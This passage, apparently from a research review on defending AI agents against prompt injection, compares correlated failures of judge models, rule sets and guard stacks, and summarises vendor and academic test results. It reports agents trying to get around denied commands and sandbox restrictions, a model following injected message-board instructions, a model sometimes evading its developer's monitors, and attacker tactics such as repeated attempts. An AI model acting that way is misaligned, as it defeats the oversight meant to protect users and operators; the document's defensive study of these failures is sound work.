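Four judges were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. Any one judge combined with the rules missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

The last column is needed because the count can exceed 1 even when the second layer adds no protection. If one layer misses 1% of attacks, another misses 10%, and the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses, the formula still gives 1.33. The count also measures overlap, not strength. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have a count of 2 but still let a quarter of attacks through.

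A simpler comparison counts what a new layer catches among the dangerous actions that three judges all missed. The four possible trios of the four judges missed 98 dangerous actions in total, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. The remaining judge caught 22 of the 98 (22%), although a judge working alone stops about 87% of dangerous actions on average. The rules caught 86 of the 98 (88%), close to the 86% of all dangerous actions that they stop. An action that got past three judges was therefore much more likely to get past the fourth, but the rules were about as likely to stop it as any other dangerous action.

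Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Yang added a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a fifth judge and tested it on two of the three sets of actions. Together, the DeepSeek and OpenAI judges were worth 1.26 layers, which is within the range for two Anthropic models.

### A better layer that added nothing

Yang also added a set of rules written for cloud services, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the strict definition. But the expanded rules caught none of the actions that both the original rules and the trios of judges had missed. Nearly all of the improvement occurred on one set of actions, where all four judges had already caught every newly blocked action.

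Hierarchy training removed many failures in the fixed tests, but a classifier in front of the model might already have stopped the same attacks. The model's score would then rise while the number of attacks that reach their goal stayed the same. Conversely, a layer that performs poorly alone can still catch what other layers miss. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught nine of the trios' 98 misses.

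### Why the rules may do worse elsewhere

The rules' strong results depend partly on which actions they were tested on. Yang developed the rules, and all three sets of actions come from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one set and, on another, added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. On the third set, which covers cloud accounts, databases and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). The advantage of pairing rules with a judge also mostly disappeared on this set. Under the strict definition, such a pair did better than a pair of judges in only one of twelve comparisons.

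In a test on another team's data, the failures of the rules and the judges were less independent. The rules missed 77% of the 558 risky pieces of command-line code, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 means that failures overlap as much as possible and 1 means that they are independent, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so pairing a judge with the rules still gave more independent failures than pairing two judges.

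Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, even on the main data. Yang planned to accept independence if a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs met this standard, and for three of them the sample was too small to meet it even if the failures had been perfectly independent. At most, the data show that no link was detectable.

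The most serious limitation is that the evaluation included no adaptive attacker. Anyone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from someone who targets the actions both layers miss. Pattern matching is a weak external control here because it depends on how the attacker words the action.

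The finding about the judges is more robust than the one about the rules. An older Anthropic model had answered 50 of the 112 batches intended for Claude Opus 5, so Yang repeated the collection with the versions of all three Anthropic models held fixed. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but pairs of judges still counted as only 1.20 to 1.37 layers. The judges tended to fail together even though their individual accuracy changed with the model version and the way the test was run.

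### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, but on older and smaller targets. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two open models from 2023:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers;
- two probes, which look for signs of a harmful request in the protected model's internal activity;
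- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual tokens;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a method that answers several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote.

Asking whether two layers fail together can mean asking three things: whether the same harmful requests can succeed against both layers when the attacker writes a different prompt for each, whether both layers miss the same prompt, or how often an attacker beats the whole stack. The answers can differ because two layers may each fall to a request for the same dangerous information while blocking the prompt that beat the other.

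To test whether the same requests get past different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately, three times over. On Vicuna, success against one safeguard correlated with success against another at between 0.49 and 0.65, leaving out pairs that included the guard model. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094.

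A correlation of 0.62 can arise without any safeguards because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers adjusted for how often the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation among the pairs without the guard model fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards still failed together much more often than independent layers would. The experiment could not show that any particular pairing of methods was responsible.

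The share explained by difficulty also varied. It was 34% on Llama-2 and 48% on Vicuna under a different attack. The attack on Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, too few for precise estimates. Correlations between repeated runs against the unprotected Llama-2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

Yang's comparison does not need the same control, because every gate judged the same fixed list of actions and no attack ran separately against each gate. But the two studies support each other less than Yang suggests. Yang cites correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper as similar to those between judges, but in the current version, correlations of that size appear with no safeguard in place.

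### Layers that do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts, so in both cases the user received whatever the unprotected model would have said. Four of the seven safeguards changed the outcome for few or none of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

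The researchers therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every comparison. Without it, one can easily mistake a useless pair of layers for a pair with a shared weakness. A count of blocked attacks can also mislead. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated with those of the unprotected model at 0.965 because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A company's count of the injections its filter stops is similarly misleading if the model behind the filter would have ignored them.

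The guard model was the strongest layer in the stack, cutting the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. Another automated attacker, which rewrote its requests after reading the model's replies, got past the guard model 19% of the time, about six times as often. It did so with about a thirtieth of the search budget, although it did worse against every other safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of overlap describes one combination of stack, attacker and protected model, and may not hold for another.

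### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who tests each layer separately might predict that an attacker can beat the stack only on requests that succeeded against every layer individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with attacks on assembled stacks around Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
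| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Token filter and majority vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The real stack did worse than predicted wherever the attacker succeeded often enough to allow a comparison. The six weaker safeguards together still outperformed the best of them by about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

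Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance could account for much of it. A request counts toward the prediction only if separate attacks on every layer succeeded. Two attacks on the unprotected model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The prediction for the two probes, which blocked nothing, was also 67%. Because the prediction makes even a defense that blocks nothing look useful, the results are a good reason to distrust such predictions but weaker evidence that layers undermine each other.

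Interactions between the safeguards seem to affect how often harmless requests are refused. Vicuna without safeguards refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to look risky, the stack answered two.

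Attacks designed for layered defenses can succeed much more often than standard ones. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 71% success rate for such an attack against a pipeline on which a standard attack had a 0% success rate.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Larger studies of ordinary questions also suggest that buying the second layer from another company gives limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random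 choice.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, a regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (about 7) or a shared architecture (about 8).

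These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't directly measure joint miss rates, and a security layer can usually miss an attack only by letting it through. The results are still relevant because models that found a question hard and guessed would spread their answers across the wrong options. Choosing the same one suggests a shared misunderstanding, although a question may also contain one wrong answer that would tempt anybody.

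In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. The overestimate was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently, by comparing how often two models give the same answer with how often they would if each were right at its usual rate and otherwise guessed. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

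Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A monitor may thus be most lenient toward the model it most resembles, so a copy of the protected model seems like a poor choice of monitor. However, the copy OpenAI used to monitor GPT-5-Mini did appear to stop some attacks.

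Both studies used models available by early 2025 and questions with known answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. Yang's judges are newer and their task is closer to security, but judges from different companies also failed together.

### Why the failures coincide

The simplest explanation is that some attacks are hard for every layer. Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary software that shared difficulty is enough to make separately built programs fail together, and it accounts for much of the overlap in Alotaibi and Ahmed's data. Yang tried to measure its contribution by counting how many of the other layers missed each action. By this measure, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses between judges. The estimate was higher when only the judges' misses counted toward difficulty, and lower when the rules' misses counted too. Yang concludes that the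 share cannot be determined from these data.

That sensitivity suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. The actions that defeated several judges were hard for language models but not especially hard for the rules, and the reason may well be something the models have in common. Measuring difficulty by other models' failures cannot distinguish a hard attack from a shared weakness, so adjusting for difficulty can remove the effect the adjustment was meant to isolate.

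Models may share weaknesses because their developers train them on much of the same public text. None of these studies varied the data while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it. They also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty being the main cause of the trend, at least for exam-style questions.

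There is less evidence that shared architecture generally explains why models make similar errors. It was associated with higher agreement in Kim and colleagues' regression, but accurate models had similar errors even when their architectures differed. Goel and colleagues included models based on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

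Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different kind of sharing to matter, since all their safeguards surround the same model. An input that disrupts that model's safety behavior might also disrupt a probe reading its internal activity. Their experiment did not test this, which would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed. If the shared model causes the safeguards to fail together, they predict that making its safety training more thorough would reduce the correlation between otherwise unchanged safeguards. Deep enough hierarchy training could therefore help the layers around a model as well as the model itself, but this hypothesis is untested.

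These explanations suggest different remedies. If layers share weaknesses because of their training data, training them on different attacks could help. If some attacks are hard for any system that has to interpret text, adding another model will help little, even one from another company, and a developer would do better to limit what the agent can do. Current evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations, but it gives a developer more reason to add a different kind of mechanism than to add another company's chat model.

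### Measuring a trained hierarchy as a layer

A trained hierarchy might share fewer failures with other layers than two judges share with each other. A judge in Yang's experiment reads a proposed action, whereas a hierarchy-trained model reads the injection while trying to do its task. If an injected email causes an assistant to forward an inbox, a judge that sees only the forwarding command may still block it. But a classifier that screens the email reads the same text as the assistant and may fail on the same attack. The hierarchy's overlap in failures with a judge could easily differ from its overlap with a classifier, and neither has been measured.

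To measure how far hierarchy training reduces the joint miss rate, researchers would need the same model before and after training, with the other layers unchanged. They would run one set of injections through every layer with blocking switched off, so that an early block did not hide what the later layers would have done. If training greatly improved the model's own score but left the joint rate unchanged, that would repeat the result of the cloud rules.

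A trained instruction hierarchy is harder to score than a classifier because it doesn't label inputs as attacks. Researchers have to decide whether the model carried out the injected instruction. The same model may obey an injection once and ignore it the next time, so they would have to run each attack several times. Repeated runs on the model without hierarchy training or other layers would show how much the results agree when there is no defense.

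The attacks must also succeed often enough for joint misses to be measured. Two layers that each miss 5% of 1,000 attacks would have two or three joint misses if they were independent, but about 23 if their failures correlated as strongly as those of Yang's judges, which would be an obvious difference. If each layer missed only 1%, a correlation of 0.1 would produce only about one joint miss, too few to tell from chance. GPT-5-Mini resisted essentially every attack in OpenAI's internal benchmark after hierarchy training, so that benchmark could not be used to measure how its failures overlap with another layer's.

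Harder attacks have to come from people or programs that adapt, and the guard model's results show that testing with one kind of attacker is not enough. A full test would include fixed attacks, attacks tuned to each layer, attacks tuned to the whole stack, and stray instructions that nobody intended as attacks. It would also record how many ordinary tasks the stack still completes.

Researchers could start with attacks that have already beaten a hierarchy-trained model. Workers paid by OpenAI succeeded on 31 tasks against the trained GPT-5-Mini when it had no monitor. Replaying those conversations through a classifier, another company's model and a set of fixed rules would show how many each one stops. The sample is small, and the workers were not trying to get past those layers, so the results would probably overstate how well the layers work. Even so, there would be little reason to include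 a layer that stopped few of the 31.

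## Tests of trained models combined with controls outside the model

An external control, such as a limit on where an assistant can send email, restricts what the assistant can do whether or not an attacker has fooled it. Training changes how often such attacks succeed.

### Frequency and damage

The expected loss from prompt injection over some period is

expected loss = N × p × D

where N is the number of attacks the assistant meets, p is the chance that an attack diverts it, and D is the average damage when one does. Hierarchy training lowers p. Permissions, sandboxes and human approval lower D because they leave a diverted model less able to cause harm.

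The formula is exact only if D is the average over attacks that succeed. After training, those attacks will probably come from more skilled people, who also make better use of the access they gain. D may therefore rise as p falls, so halving p may cut the loss by less than half.

Attackers who can keep revising their attempts push p toward 1, but their persistence does not weaken a correctly enforced limit on D. If a single successful attack would ruin an organization, the limit on D matters more than the average.

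### Three attacks on the email assistant

Suppose the assistant can read a user's mail and send messages, but only to addresses inside the company.

A planted email tells the trained model to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model will probably ignore the order. If it doesn't, the sending function rejects the address, however persuasive the email was.

Another email tells the assistant to write to the finance department in the user's name and give a new bank account for a supplier. The assistant's job includes writing to colleagues, so the permission allows it. Training may stop this attack. A confirmation step that shows the user the message before it is sent may also stop it, if the user reads the message and notices the problem.

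A third email contains a line telling the assistant to report, falsely, that the legal department has approved a contract. The user asks for a summary of the thread and gets the false statement. The assistant has used no tool, so there is no tool call to forbid or approve. Training the model to rank instructions may help because the line is an instruction. If the email instead contained only the false claim that the legal department had approved the contract, this training would help less, and the user would have to check with the department.

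| Attack | Trained hierarchy | Limit on addresses | Approval before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox forwarded outside | Often stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the user notices |
| False message to finance | Often stops it | No effect | Stops it if the user notices |
| False summary | May stop an order, less useful against a lie | No effect | No effect |

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on 1,000 attacks a year, of which 20% divert the untrained model and 2% divert the trained one, and on an address limit that never fails.

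| Attack | Attacks | Damage each | No protection | Training alone | Address limit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox forwarded outside | 600 | $10,000 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| False message to finance | 300 | $2,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| False summary | 100 | $500 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss | 1,000 | | $1,330,000 | $133,000 | $130,000 | $13,000 |

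Each protection alone cuts the loss about tenfold, and together they cut it about a hundredfold. The address limit eliminates the most expensive attack, while training reduces all three attacks.

Attackers will change this mix once they learn that outside addresses fail. If the 600 attackers who wanted the inbox target the finance department instead, the expected loss rises from $130,000 to $370,000 with the address limit alone, and from $13,000 to $37,000 with both protections. The address limit still helps because it forces attackers into a less profitable crime, but more of the remaining protection now comes from training.

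Attackers may instead keep the original mix and refine their texts until half of them divert the trained model. The expected loss with training alone would then be $3,325,000, more than with the untrained model and attackers who did not adapt. Adding the address limit would reduce the expected loss to $325,000.

### Developers' results with and without safeguards

Most published figures for whole systems come from the companies that sell those systems. The most useful set is in Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. It reports tests of four Claude models in a web browser, each with no added safeguards, with earlier safeguards and with improved ones. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

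| Model | Model only | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by 80% to 86%, depending on the model. Using a better model still helped when these safeguards were in place. Attacks succeeded 42% less often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards, and 26% less often with the improved ones. If the safeguards had stopped the same share of otherwise successful attacks on both models, the rate for Opus 4.5 would have been 1.1% instead of 1.4%. Each measured rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could explain that difference.

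The earlier safeguards cut the attack success rate by 22% for Sonnet 4.5 but only 5% for the better model, Opus 4.5. This may be because Opus 4.5 already resisted most of the attacks the safeguards could catch. Chance could also explain some of the difference, and the models differ in many ways besides how Anthropic trained them to rank instructions.

Later tests gave very different results depending on where the agent worked. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model. In a browser, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% on the same newer test, so Opus 4.8's higher rate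 without safeguards doesn't mean that models had become easier to attack since Opus 4.5.

Safeguards protected Claude Opus 4.6 much less when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

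Safeguards that block most individual attacks could still produce the 57.1% figure, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the safeguards stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 17.8% to about 1.8%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

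Graphical interfaces may also be harder to protect with permissions. A forwarding function can check the address it receives, but an agent that controls a mouse and keyboard may need one broad permission to click and type. If so, D is hardest to limit where p is high. The weakness persists in newer small models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both did better than Haiku 5.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, and Haiku's weak spot there was mainly the operation of graphical interfaces. For the most part, these results describe the models without the safeguards that surround them in production.

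No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies only to the attacker used in the test, and Kurakin and colleagues found that stronger attackers could reduce a perfect score to a poor one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

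OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model and for the protected system, but on different tests. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries, so failures fell by a factor of about eighteen. On tests of the instruction hierarchy, where a user tries to override the system or developer, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

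In a harder external test, Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks, selected from its competitions, on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI gives no matching figure for Astra without safeguards, so this result doesn't show how much of the protection came from training.

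Comparisons between companies are also unreliable when the figures come from separate reports. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures for a Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same number of attempts, presumably because the attacks or settings differed.

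### Safeguards that are also models

Little of this evidence tests external controls alone. "Safeguards" in these reports can mean a classifier, a second language model, a sandbox or a combination. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes two safeguards Anthropic added. One is a model-based classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. The other is an external control, an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit.

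The distinction matters because Yang found that language models tend to miss the same dangerous actions. A large improvement "with safeguards" shows that the extra layers helped against a particular attacker, but not how much a permission or a sandbox would add.

Settling the question would require a study of four versions of one system, with hierarchy training only, with a fixed set of permissions only, with both, and with neither. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest independent studies vary the model or the protection but do not isolate the effect of each.

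One such study tested a chatbot that answers questions from retrieved documents. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, placed three layers around GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The layers work as follows:

- a list of patterns and a trained classifier screen what the user types;
- the software that assembles the prompt marks where each text came from and tells the model that retrieved documents cannot override the operator;
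- a set of rules and a detector check the answer before the user sees it.

Each layer covers a gap in another. A filter on the user's message misses a poisoned document from the knowledge base, and a model may not follow its instruction hierarchy. A check on the answer runs after an injection has reached the model, but it can still block the result before the user sees it.

On 5,080 benign and adversarial samples, the three layers cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best single-layer defense. These results support layering for a chatbot, but the hierarchy came from the prompt rather than from training, and two of the three layers include trained detectors. Ahmed and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited queries, but a fixed set of samples does not measure what such an attacker could achieve.

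They also report that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. Whether this is evidence that the layers complement each other depends on how researchers measure contributions. If they measure them by removing layers, a combined effect larger than the sum can mean that the layers duplicate each other. Suppose two independent layers each let through half of all attacks. Together they let through a quarter, a reduction of 75 percentage points. Removing either layer raises the rate to 50%, so each contributes 25 points and the two add up to only 50. The gap is larger for two identical layers, which together reduce the rate by 50 points but have contributions that add up to zero, because removing either one changes nothing.

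The framework's false positive rate was 4.8%, which could disrupt ordinary use. If 1,000 of every million messages were attacks, the layers would prevent about 600 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They would also wrongly flag about 48,000 legitimate messages, or 80 for each attack prevented.

### Permitted actions with the wrong purpose

The false message to finance passes the address limit because the limit checks only where a message is going. Stricter software could also check where the message's contents came from. Microsoft's FIDES does this by labeling data for confidentiality and trustworthiness as an agent uses it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as a deterministic control that Microsoft combines with hardened prompts and filters. In the finance example, the new account number would be labeled as coming from a stranger's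 email, and a rule could keep it out of any message about payments. But the same rule would stop the assistant from passing on a real change of account.

Another option is checking whether an action suits the job an organization deployed the agent to do. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (Microsoft, 2026) build a profile of each agent from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data and limits. For example, analyzing a malicious prompt fits a security agent's profile, but following that prompt never fits a travel planner's profile.

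The test used more than 10,000 recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark and measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC was 0.843 for a detector given no information about the agent, 0.897 for one given the agent's raw configuration and 0.949 for one given the profile. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's current request, scored 0.909.

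This is evidence that information about an agent's purpose helps identify misuse that permissions allow. However, the detector still ranks the two runs in the wrong order in about 5% of pairs, and the results are Microsoft's own. The profile also has to be specific. An email assistant is meant to send messages to colleagues, so the false message to finance would look normal unless the profile said that the assistant must not announce changes to payment details.

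### Agents that look for a way around

Training and permissions are harder to separate when an agent responds to a refusal by trying something else. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its Codex coding agent. Commands that stay inside a sandbox run freely, while a second model judges certain commands that would run outside it. If that model blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantively similar.

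Each test began just after a denial. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs. In nearly all of these attempts it repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

The models obeyed restrictions in their environment, such as an "access denied" error, less often. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's training did not include them. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and the tests left out other controls that might have blocked the workarounds.

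These agents were not under attack and were only trying to finish their work, but the results are still relevant to the loss formula. D depends on what the software actually prevents, and an agent that tests a restriction repeatedly is more likely to find a fault in it. Training a model to accept a refusal can therefore make an imperfect restriction more effective, as well as lower p. An injected order to evade the restriction would be a harder test.

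Isolation can also fail to keep out hostile text. In another of OpenAI's tests, a browsing agent had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board stored in the browser's cache. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples, and Astra in none. Isolation would have limited what the agent could send out, but its training determined whether it followed the instructions.

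### The burden on human approvers

Training a model to propose fewer harmful actions may save little work for the people who approve its actions, depending on when the system asks them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant must ask a user to approve every message it sends. Each month it has 1,000 legitimate messages to send and also meets 50 injections that order it to send something. Before training, the assistant follows ten of the injections, so the user sees 1,010 requests. After training, it follows only one, and the user sees 1,001 requests, a drop of less than 1%.

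The share of harmful requests has meanwhile fallen from about 1% to 0.1%, which may make the user less careful. But the user would have to become extremely careless to cancel the benefit. Someone who approved every request without reading it after training would let through about as many harmful requests as someone who missed one in ten of them before training.

Controls that require approval only in unusual cases reduce the work much more. Auto-review sends a command to the second model, instead of a person, only when the command would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's Safe Url prompts the user only about suspected data leaks, and Blockchain News reports that the prompt shows exactly what the agent would send, so the user has something specific to check.

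OpenAI also tested a policy that tells the model itself when to stop and ask. The agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often something went wrong.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
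| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of the bad outcomes for Sol but only about an eighth for Astra. If it had worked as well for Astra as for Sol, Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes would have fallen to 1.4%. The policy seems to have mostly prevented mistakes that Astra no longer made, so in this test a better model and a request for approval partly substituted for each other. The test did not involve injections. Because the policy is an instruction to the model and not an external control, an attacker who diverts the model may also stop it from asking for approval.

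Better training can reduce work for people who review only the cases a monitor flags. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about 53% less often than Sol for more serious misbehavior. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. Some of the decline in flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitors missed, although OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra behaved better.

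### When permissions replace training, and what they cost

Strict permissions can make resistance to injection nearly irrelevant for a narrow task. If an attacker diverts an assistant that can only sort mail into folders, the assistant might misfile a message, but the user could move it back. Training would still lower p, but it would prevent little damage. In the invented example above, training saved $1,197,000 a year without the address limit and $117,000 with it.

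For more varied work, permissions that strict can remove most of the reason for having an agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by 15.7 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 82 points. To see when that exchange pays, let a be the share of tasks that meet an attack, D the damage from a successful one, and v the value of a completed task. CaMeL prevents 0.157aD of damage per task and gives up 0.82v of value, so it is worth using when

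aD > 5.2v.

If one task in a thousand encounters an attack, the harm from a successful attack would have to exceed 5,200 times the value of a completed task to justify the lost tasks. A payment agent might meet that condition, but an assistant that books meeting rooms almost certainly would not. The figures come from a benchmark built around false information, so the threshold would differ elsewhere. A system designed for one job could also lose far fewer tasks.

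Where strict permissions are impractical, a developer has to rely more on training and on checks that sometimes fail. A lower p can also lead organizations to loosen their existing permissions. One early tester of Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Help Net Security, let it work across six code repositories overnight for more than 18 hours without supervision. If training cuts p to a tenth of its previous value and a company responds by granting access that could allow ten times as much damage, N × p × D stays the same, but each successful attack could do ten times as much damage.

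## Reports from deployed systems and security agencies

Unlike a tester, a company that releases an assistant can't control how many attacks it will face or how skilled the attackers will be. It has to estimate both from surveys of the public web, developers' disclosures about their own products, and the few incidents that researchers have analyzed in public. These sources give a fairly clear picture of casual attacks but a poor one of skilled attacks.

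### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems, using the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and collected every page that contained one. Many matches were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, judging near-identical cases as a group. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

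Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections. The table sorts all 15,387 by apparent purpose, and one injection can appear in several rows. A host is roughly one website or server.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
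| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Serious attacks were rare. Thirteen injections were attempts to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the model's system prompt. Another 157, listed in the table as disruption, were attempts to insert commands, some of them destructive. Together these made up about 1% of the total. Promotion, much of it aimed at AI search, made up about 10%.

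Khodayari and colleagues did not count pranks separately, and the largest category is hard to interpret. The most common text, a request for random numbers, had 3,504 copies. It could be a joke, sabotage, or a site owner's attempt to spoil the data that AI companies collect. The last explanation probably covers many cases, because site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections in the archive, and at least 1,617 of the survey's 2,042 hosts had both disruptive and protective injections.

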